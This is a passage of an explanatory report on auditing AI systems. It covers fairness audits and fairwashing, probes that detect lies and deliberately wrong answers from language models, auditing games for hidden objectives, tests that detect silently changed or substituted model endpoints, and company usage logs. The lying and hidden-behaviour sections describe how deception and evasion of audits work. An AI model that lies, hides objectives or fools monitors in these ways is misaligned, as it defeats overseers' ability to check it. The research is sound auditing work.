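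Synthetic records, which software generates to resemble the real data without exposing anyone, gave the worst estimates. One generator, PrivBayes, made every model look fair, including those with large disparities. The other generators preserved some of the difference between fair and unfair models but always understated it. In the results Zaccour and colleagues tabulate, at most 8 percent of estimates from synthetic records fell inside the baseline range. The test data that New York's hiring rules allow can be synthetic, so a biased tool could pass an audit there because the records understate its disparities.

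Building a copy of the model worked about as well as having its predictions, as long as the auditor had considerably more data and an accurate description of the model's type and settings, but few outsiders would have either.

These results support O'Neil's preference for full historical records. With complete data and a reasonable sample size, the simulated auditors were very unlikely to reach the wrong verdict. The simulated audits were easier than many real ones in one respect, because the records always included each person's race and true outcome, which real records often lack.

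*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary, concludes that incomplete data usually hide disparities, so people should take an audit seriously if it finds one despite poor data. In the researchers' own experiments, however, an audit of a fair model found a false disparity when the disadvantaged group had more missing values. An auditor can check for this problem by comparing how many values are missing in each group.

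### Swapped answers

Even complete records are useless if the company has falsified them. In fairwashing, a company gives auditors answers that look compliant while treating users differently. Goyal and colleagues' second task simulates one form of this, in which a developer receives one input but reports the model's response to another. For example, if the model rejects a job applicant, a company could report the model's response to a similar applicant who was accepted.

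The researchers made the swaps hard to detect. For each query, they looked for inputs that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence and picked the one most similar to the original. They trained 1,500 more small classifiers and used the probe to predict whether each response was honest.

A probe that saw only the yes-or-no decision scored an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A plausible "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard. Together, these gains brought the average to only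 about 0.69. Extra data helped little beyond around 100 query points per model.

How well access exposes cheating also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the developer simply chose the most similar input with the opposite decision. Such inputs tend to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and a probe with access to the raw score detected the swaps almost perfectly.

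The success of an audit can therefore depend on one extra number, and researchers disagree about whether access to that number counts as black-box. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports an audit "through queries alone" in which the auditor receives each model's log-odds, the raw score that Goyal and colleagues place one level above the bare output. That is reasonable for a clinical tool that normally outputs a risk estimate, but it means that results from the two experiments are not directly comparable, even though the lowest level of access is called black-box in both.

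The simulated developer passed on the real hidden layers for the swapped input, so the experiment does not show what happens if a developer falsifies those layers too. Goyal and colleagues think that forging several consistent layers would be harder than changing one answer, which seems right. Black-box auditors may still be able to catch a cheating developer by comparing the reported answers with other evidence, a problem that has its own mathematical theory.

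### Lies told by language models

The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). The probe's task was to classify whether a model's reply was a lie. In the training examples, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. For example, when Llama was told to deceive and asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, it replied that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A reply counted as a lie only if the model normally answered that question correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

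The table gives the average AUROC over the four models, using the largest probe.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and logprobs | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Text, logprobs and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Text, logprobs and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

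The table shows that an auditor needs roughly 3,000 transcripts to score about 0.87 with the text alone, or roughly 1,000 with logprobs as well. In this range, adding logprobs improves the score about as much as tripling the number of transcripts.

More transcripts did not make up for lack of access to a hidden layer. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and logprobs scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 average with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. However, each model's training set had only about 300 different statements, so the larger samples mostly added new replies to the same statements. A more varied sample might have narrowed the difference.

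Nearly all of the benefit from hidden layers came from the one closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. If this holds more widely, a company could give auditors most of what they need without exposing the whole model. But the benefit varied considerably between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, full access added 0.08 to Gemma's text-only score of 0.91 and 0.21 to Mistral's 0.78. A regulator that set its access requirements by testing Gemma would require too little access for auditing Mistral.

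Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on other kinds of lies. In some, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, or deliberately picks a wrong option. In others, the model describes its own character as the opposite of what it usually claims. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Scores ranged from 0.87 for Qwen's false denials to about chance when Llama and Mistral picked wrong options.

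More data sometimes made this worse. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on the new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes with access to hidden layers, while probes without it improved slightly. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned details specific to the first kind of lie, including traces of the instruction to deceive. The model received the system prompt but the probe did not, so the model's hidden layers could carry signs of it. Some of the apparent advantage of hidden layers may therefore come from detecting that instruction. A company's chatbot would rarely have such an instruction, and an auditor who relied on the 0.99 would greatly overestimate the chance of catching its lies.

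### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these tasks the auditor knows what to look for. Some researchers have instead run auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask others to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the flaw was a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, but a team with only API access did not.

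This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from a single game with a handful of teams, which may have differed in skill and luck as well as access. The successful side also had both the weights and the training data. If the decisive clue was in the training data, the game supports outside-the-box access but is little evidence about the value of weights.

*AuditBench* (2026), a larger test, suggests a different conclusion. An AI agent investigates a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, and the researchers measure how often it correctly identifies the behaviour when they add one tool at a time to its standard ones. The models rarely disclosed their hidden behaviours when asked, but ordinary prompting still produced evidence about many of them. The most successful tools were black-box ones with supporting software to help the agent question the model.

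Tools that read the model's activations did less well. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models trained on synthetic documents and then given adversarial training. They made almost no difference for another group of models.

These results suggest that current tools for reading activations do not extract much that good questioning would miss. They can't mean that white-box access leaves an auditor worse off, because it includes everything that black-box access does. The results also give auditors a reason to ask how a model was trained. A tool that had the model continue a piece of text worked particularly well on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents, and an auditor with only black-box access would not normally know that a model had been trained this way.

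## Repeated tests that show when a deployed model has changed

An audit's findings may no longer apply once the company replaces the model, edits the system prompt or reconfigures its servers. Repeating the questions every day, as Full Fact did, does not show whether this has happened, because random sampling also changes the answers. Statistical tests can distinguish the two causes, and some of these tests cost less than a dollar a year per endpoint.

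### Changes that users noticed first

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. On 14 May, someone edited the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic, and it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the edit unauthorised and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change (IT-Online; Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

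In July, Grok's published prompts did not include the instructions that xAI later blamed for the model's offensive posts. An update on 7 July put old instructions back into Grok's prompt, including one that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, by xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison compared that account with the prompts on GitHub. He reported that the line about offending people did not appear in their published history and that xAI was updating the public copy by hand. The published prompts did show a different instruction, added a few days earlier, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according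 to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three technical faults in the company's servers. The first began on 5 August, when the company misrouted 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third came from a bug in a compiler (the software that translates a program for a particular chip) and sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. A prompt that worked on one request could fail on the next.

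An auditor's results would have depended heavily on where they tested. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18 percent.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. At first the company could not distinguish users' complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it started investigating because the complaints continued.

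Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. On 26 March, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep final responses under about 100 words, which, together with other prompt changes, made the tool worse at programming. None of this affected the API, so an outsider who tested Claude through it every hour would have missed all three changes. API tests would probably have missed the Grok incidents too, since xAI traced them to the bot on X.

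### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure such changes. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. One task asked the model whether a number was prime and told it to think step by step. The June version did far worse on this task, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

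But all 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On this reading, GPT-4's usual guess had changed but its skill at arithmetic had not. The article distinguished between a model's capabilities and its behaviour. Capabilities come mostly from an expensive first stage of training that companies rarely repeat, whereas companies regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning. The article made a similar objection to the programming results. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered had fallen steeply, but the newer version was adding text around the code, and the study had not checked whether the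 code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues added 500 random composite numbers in a revision that October. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The average length of GPT-4's replies dropped from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and gave only an answer. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 percent. Most of the decline therefore came from the model no longer following that instruction.

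The revision also suggests that the newsletter went too far in calling all the models equally bad at the task, since a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50 percent, not 84. However, the newsletter's composites were harder, because it excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of the composites in the researchers' range are even. The March version may have been able to recognise easy composites but not hard ones.

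Whichever explanation is right, the change was real and costly for a business whose software relied on the old prompt. Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions directly because OpenAI had labelled them and kept both available. But an auditor usually has one endpoint with one name, and must first find out whether anything has changed.

### Comparing two samples of text

Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that an endpoint gives the reply *y* to a prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for a second endpoint, or for the same endpoint on another date. The null hypothesis is that *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt and every reply. One prompt for which the probabilities clearly differ is enough to reject it. Failing to reject it is weaker evidence, because the auditor can try only a few prompts.

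Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin put the problem in this form and proposed a test, Model Equality Testing. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt from both endpoints and measures how similar they are, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character. If the endpoints are identical, a reply from one should resemble replies from the other as much as it resembles those from its own. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is in its squared form

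average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Suppose two replies from the same sample match at 40 percent of positions on average, and two replies from different samples match at 34 percent. The statistic is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.12. To find out whether chance alone could produce 0.12, the auditor pools all the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits give a value that large, the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ.

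The method needs only text, but comparing characters can exaggerate trivial differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the method flagged one company's copy of the open model Mistral 7B in every trial. The company's API left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the method flagged the copy in only 21 percent of trials.

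The other difficulty is price, because detecting a small change takes many replies. An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models on standard questions four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking log probabilities

APIs that return logprobs usually give them for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so each response contains several precise numbers instead of one randomly sampled token. Chauvin and colleagues use these numbers in a test they call logprob tracking. They send the letter "x" and request one token in reply.

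The logprobs still fluctuate slightly when nobody has changed the model. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic gets rounded. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The auditor therefore sends the prompt *N* times in each of two periods and compares averages. If *āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ and *āᵢ*⁽²⁾ are the average logprobs of token *i* in the first and second periods, and *n* tokens appear in the lists altogether, the test statistic is

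*S* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |*āᵢ*⁽¹⁾ − *āᵢ*⁽²⁾|.

When a token is missing from one response's list, its logprob can't be higher than the lowest one listed, so the auditor fills in that value.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.30, −1.50 and −3.20 in June, and −0.35, −1.40 and −3.35 in July. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so *S* = 0.10. The auditor then pools the June and July responses and splits them at random 1,000 times, as in Model Equality Testing. If 8 of the splits give an *S* of at least 0.10, the *p*-value is 0.008, and the auditor concludes that the endpoint has changed.

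To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models. They fine-tuned some on 1 to 512 examples, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They checked how well three tests could distinguish the altered copies from the originals. The prices below assume that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour and pays the rates OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1.

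| Test | Prompts | AUROC | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a benchmark | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, replies of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | The letter "x", one token in reply | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Logprob tracking is as accurate as the benchmark, within the margin of error, and more than a thousand times cheaper. It needs only one prompt because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights a little, which affects even its response to a meaningless one-letter prompt. All three tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that alters the model much less.

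Because the test was so cheap, the researchers could query 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run hourly, would raise about 440 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they needed a stricter rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule misses the subtle changes that the test could detect in the laboratory.

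Even so, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. Most of the changes remain unconfirmed. The researchers asked four providers about earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

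The tests found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

The main limitation is that few providers return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23 percent) returned them. Providers can also obstruct the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 for requests made through OpenRouter, which makes each query more expensive. A provider that recognised the letter "x" as a test could store the old response and keep returning it, although the auditor could switch to another prompt.

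### Prompts on which two tokens tie

An auditor without access to logprobs can get similar precision by finding prompts on which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are tied and sending those prompts at the lowest temperature the API allows, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls these prompts border inputs.

To see why this works, suppose that only two tokens matter and that the first one's raw score exceeds the second's by *g*. At temperature *T*, the model draws the first token with probability

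*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/*T*)).

If the scores are tied, *g* = 0 and *p* is 50 percent at any temperature. If a small update then raises *g* to 0.01, *p* becomes 50.25 percent at temperature 1, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of queries to be confident of the difference. At temperature 0.001, *p* becomes 99.995 percent. The endpoint used to return each of the two tokens about half the time and now returns the same one almost every time, which a handful of queries will show.

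Without a tie, a low temperature instead hides small changes. If *g* was 0.50 before the update and 0.51 after, the model gives the first token almost every time in both cases.

The researchers prove a general version of this. How easily the best possible test can detect a small change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. With two tokens, the square of that ratio is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²/*T*², where *d* is the rate at which the update moves the gap between the scores. As *T* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if the tokens are tied, because *p*(1 − *p*) stays at ¼. If they aren't tied, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/*T*² grows, so the ratio falls to zero.

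Two scores can be exactly equal because computers round them to a limited number of digits. Without rounding, this would almost never happen. Fluctuations from batching can also tip a near-tie either way. The auditor finds ties by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. In a two-way tie, each token is equally likely on every draw. The auditor misses the tie only if all three draws agree, which has probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼, so three draws reveal it with probability ¾.

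One border input is not enough for monitoring. If the auditor later sends it three more times, an unchanged endpoint will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, which looks like a change. With five border inputs, the chance that this happens with all five is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers therefore use five where they can find them and record 50 answers to each as a reference. At every check, they send each input three more times and compare the new answers with the reference.

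On an enlarged version of the earlier benchmark, this test reached an AUROC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing test that also used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The researchers then checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8 of them, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds. One of the changes matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

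The researchers also chose the 53 endpoints from a list of 93, monitoring only those where they had found a tie. In a later search, they found at least one tie at 78 percent of 131 endpoints. The candidate endpoints were cheap, so the results provide little evidence about the most expensive models. The method also fails when a model reasons before it answers and the API hides the reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token.

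Brief or partial faults are harder to detect. The study counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would not have counted xAI's faulty update of July 2025, which was live for 16 hours. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8 percent of requests, a check with 15 queries would have had an 89 percent chance of never reaching a faulty server, assuming each request was routed independently. In fact, after one request went to a faulty server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some auditors would have seen the fault repeatedly and most would not have seen it at all.

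### Checking that a provider serves the model it names

A provider could also cause a partial change on purpose. Many companies sell access to the same open models and can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Comparing the endpoint with its own past won't reveal this if the provider has done it from the start. But because the open model's weights are public, the auditor can run the genuine model and compare its outputs with the endpoint's.

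The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues does this with one request per prompt. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, taken from real conversations so that the provider can't easily recognise them as a test. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 replies with the genuine model, then scores all 101 by how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens tend to be. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, its positions *r*, as fractions between 0 and 1, should therefore be spread evenly. The auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and calculates

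*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²,

where *n* is the number of prompts and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where the *i*-th position would be if the spacing were perfectly even. A large *ω*² means that the replies cluster, for instance because the endpoint keeps choosing tokens that the genuine model considers unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from 0 to 100 percent and averaged the test's power over that range. Average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 when the substitute was the same model with a hidden prompt telling it to ignore its safeguards. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for compressed copies that stored each weight in 4 bits, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies, little better than the false-alarm rate of 5 percent. An 8-bit copy behaves so much like the original that the test can barely distinguish them using 100 short replies.

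This test assumes that the auditor knows how an honest provider would run the model. Providers often choose their own temperature, cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. All of these change the model's output, so comparing it with a single reference version may lead the auditor to accuse an honest provider.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, try to allow for such settings. They reason that a setting shifts all of an endpoint's replies together, while a substitute adds individual replies that look out of place. Their test has three steps:

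1. The auditor runs each reply through the genuine model and adds up how surprising its tokens are, where a token's surprise is its logprob with the sign reversed. The auditor subtracts the total that the model would expect from its own replies and divides by the standard deviation. A reply with a total of 60, where the model expects 45 with a standard deviation of 5, scores (60 − 45)/5 = 3.
2. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up as nearly as possible to zero, and recalculates the scores at that temperature. This removes most of the shift that the provider's settings cause.
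3. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each one stays within 95 percent of the time, and uses the highest.

For short replies from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that they presumed were serving the genuine model, based on the providers' documentation and a short check of whether the endpoint applied the requested temperature. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent at every endpoint. To measure the test's power, they mixed replies from known substitutes with replies from the genuine model. When about 20 of 200 requests went to the substitute, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and reply length, and the median was 0.99. An audit cost less than 16 cents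 in API charges and used a few minutes of graphics processor time.

The test often misses substitutes that are closely related to the genuine model. When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model, power on short replies was only 0.33 or 0.42, depending on who served it. On long replies from the developer's own platform, power never exceeded 0.07, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. A provider that wants to avoid notice is also likely to choose an older release.

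The false-alarm rate depends on which settings the auditor includes. When Mei and colleagues left out the five configurations that penalise repetition, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of audits of short replies. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 percent of audits with short replies and 99 percent with long ones. Whether that endpoint is serving the model it advertises depends on what customers were promised, which a statistical test can't determine.

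Allowing for more legitimate settings also makes a test less sensitive. In the company's comparison, the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing had no power to detect 10 percent substitution once their limits covered the same legitimate settings. The company adapted both tests itself, so the comparison may favour its own method, but the trade-off is real. If a provider published its settings, auditors could use a narrower range and detect cheating with fewer queries.

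All these comparisons need the genuine model, so they don't work for Claude, Gemini or GPT models, whose weights are secret. Cryptographic proof of which model produced a reply would work for those too, but only if the provider cooperated.

### What to do after an alarm

The tests can't show whether a change made the system better or worse. They respond to a new chip as well as to a new model, and the letter "x" was chosen because it is cheap, not because it relates to anything users care about. One of the 37 changes in the logprob study was probably cosmetic. The tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests an edit to how the software splits text.

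Even the company that changes a model may not know whether the change made it better or worse. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning, its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which it considered a worthwhile trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision after a month. James Zou, one of the researchers who compared the versions of GPT-4, told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether a model is getting better or worse.

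A cheap test is therefore best used to decide when to repeat the full audit. An auditor can run it every hour and repeat the full audit, with its carefully written questions and human graders, when the test detects a change. This costs far less than repeating the full audit on a fixed schedule, and the auditor learns roughly when the old findings stopped being reliable.

### Releases that would make changes easier to find

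Providers already know when they have changed a system, and four kinds of release would save outsiders much of the work of inferring it.

The simplest measure is to attach a version identifier to every reply. It would need to cover the system prompt, filters and server configuration as well as the model, because the model did not change in the Grok and Anthropic incidents. An auditor could then tell immediately whether two different answers came from the same system. Identifiers would not reveal faults that the company had not noticed, so independent tests would still be necessary.

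A dated change log would help explain an alarm. Together AI's log let Chauvin and colleagues confirm one of their eight border-input detections, and the other seven remain unconfirmed. Logs of system prompts were rare in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems, and that Meta and DeepSeek disclosed none for the services they hosted themselves. xAI published its prompts, but the missing lines in July show that a log is unreliable if staff have to remember to update it. Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when the company deploys it.

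Fixed snapshots, old versions that stay available under a dated name, let auditors investigate what a change did. The dispute over GPT-4 made progress because critics could test both the March and June versions on new questions. The newsletter noted at the time that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, which is short for a regulator or court that wants to check an old finding.

Logprobs would make frequent monitoring affordable, but companies have a legitimate reason to hesitate to release them, because researchers have used them to work out part of the internal structure of secret models and to reconstruct hidden prompts. Monitoring needs only the top few logprobs for one token of output. A provider could limit them to a short list of test prompts, but this would make the tests easier to recognise and evade.

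The change log matters most for consumer products. Chat apps generally don't show logprobs or let users control the temperature, so neither logprob tracking nor border inputs work on them as they stand. An outsider has to compare samples of ordinary text, the most expensive and least sensitive of these methods.

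## Records of real use: company logs and donated conversations

Test questions show how a system responds to an auditor, but an auditor needs records of users' conversations to find out what happens to users and how often. How much those records reveal depends on which fields they contain and how they were selected.

### What a usage log has to contain

The table below is an invented extract from a chatbot's log. The log covers every conversation that a random sample of one in 1,000 users had in March. The letter in the second column is a stable pseudonym, a code that links one person's sessions without giving the person's name. A tool call is a request, such as a web search, that the model sends to other software.

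| Time | User | Model | System prompt | Input | Tool call | Output | Filter action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 16:02 | A | 5.1 | P12 | "I'm 15. Can you check my history essay?" | None | Corrects two dates | None |
| 9 March, 20:40 | A | 5.1 | P13 | "Who should I bet on tonight?" | Search: match odds | "Put £10 on the home side." | None |
| 9 March, 21:15 | B | 5.1 | P13 | "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | Search: a health forum | "Yes, that's fine." | Blocked; B saw "Ask a pharmacist." |
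| 12 March, 09:30 | C | 5.2 | P13 | "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | None | "No, it raises the risk of bleeding." | None |

Removing any one field leaves a question that the rest of the log can't answer:

| Without this field | The auditor can't tell |
|---|---|
| Time | Whether the wrong answer about warfarin came before or after the right one |
| User pseudonym | Whether the person who got the betting tip had said they were 15 |
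| Model version | Whether the model changed between the two answers about warfarin |
| System prompt | Whether new instructions might explain the betting tip |
| Input | What B asked, and therefore whether "Yes, that's fine" was wrong |
| Tool call | Whether the wrong answer might have come from a health forum |
| Output | What the chatbot wrote |
| Filter action | Whether B ever saw the wrong answer |
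| Sampling method | How common any of this is among all users |

The sampling method also affects how useful the pseudonym is. If the company had sampled one conversation in 1,000 instead of one user in 1,000, the chance of getting both of A's conversations would have been one in a million, so the auditor would almost never see an age and a betting tip from the same person.

Real records often lack some of these fields. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, could not identify the model used by nine of their 19 participants. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audits companion chatbots using transcripts from users of Character.AI, who can design their own characters. The transcripts don't include the characters' settings, so the audit can only describe an average over many characters and can't separate the platform's behaviour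 from what users asked for.

### Public collections of conversations

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reported in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that none of six leading developers shared any information about usage trends in August 2024. They recommended that researchers collect this information from users instead, which some had already done. The WildChat dataset contains 4.7 million conversations between 2.6 million users and a chatbot that the dataset's creators built on OpenAI's API. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from websites where visitors could try and compare models.

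The great advantage of these conversations is that anyone can read them and check claims about them. But WildChat's users knew that others would see what they wrote, so they may have left out private matters. They were also using a third party's website rather than ChatGPT, and a model can behave differently through the API. Few of them stayed long. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that nearly 95 percent had only one conversation, and that just 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

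### Companies' studies of their own logs

Companies have far better records, and some now publish statistics from them. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe as a way to study usage while preserving privacy. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user is working on, leaving out identifying details.
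2. Software groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model checks the descriptions for private information.

Researchers see the descriptions and the size of each group but never the conversations. Anthropic used the tool for its Economic Index, which began with about a million conversations from one week, filtered to those about work, according to Axios's *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025).

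*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study, took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and used a language model to classify them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. The sample excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions make sense for a study of economics, but an auditor looking for harm to teenagers or serious misuse would miss many of the relevant people.

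Even large samples contain few examples of rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002 percent of US conversations. If that figure comes directly from the sample, it represents at most five conversations, and the true rate could easily be half or double the estimate.

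The companies chose the questions in these studies. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic instead let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, investigate their own questions using about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. It could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say over the findings. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

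That finding depends on Claude's judgement of what is consequential, and nobody could read the conversations to check it. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, whose users are more casual than Claude's. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

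Anthropic also warns that the tool exaggerates problems. If Claude is asked what went wrong in a conversation, it will find something even if nothing did, and the descriptions may present ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". In an earlier check, about 3 percent of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group, but that check covered only topics, not judgements about behaviour. The company therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, which is often what an auditor most wants to know.

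### Donated records

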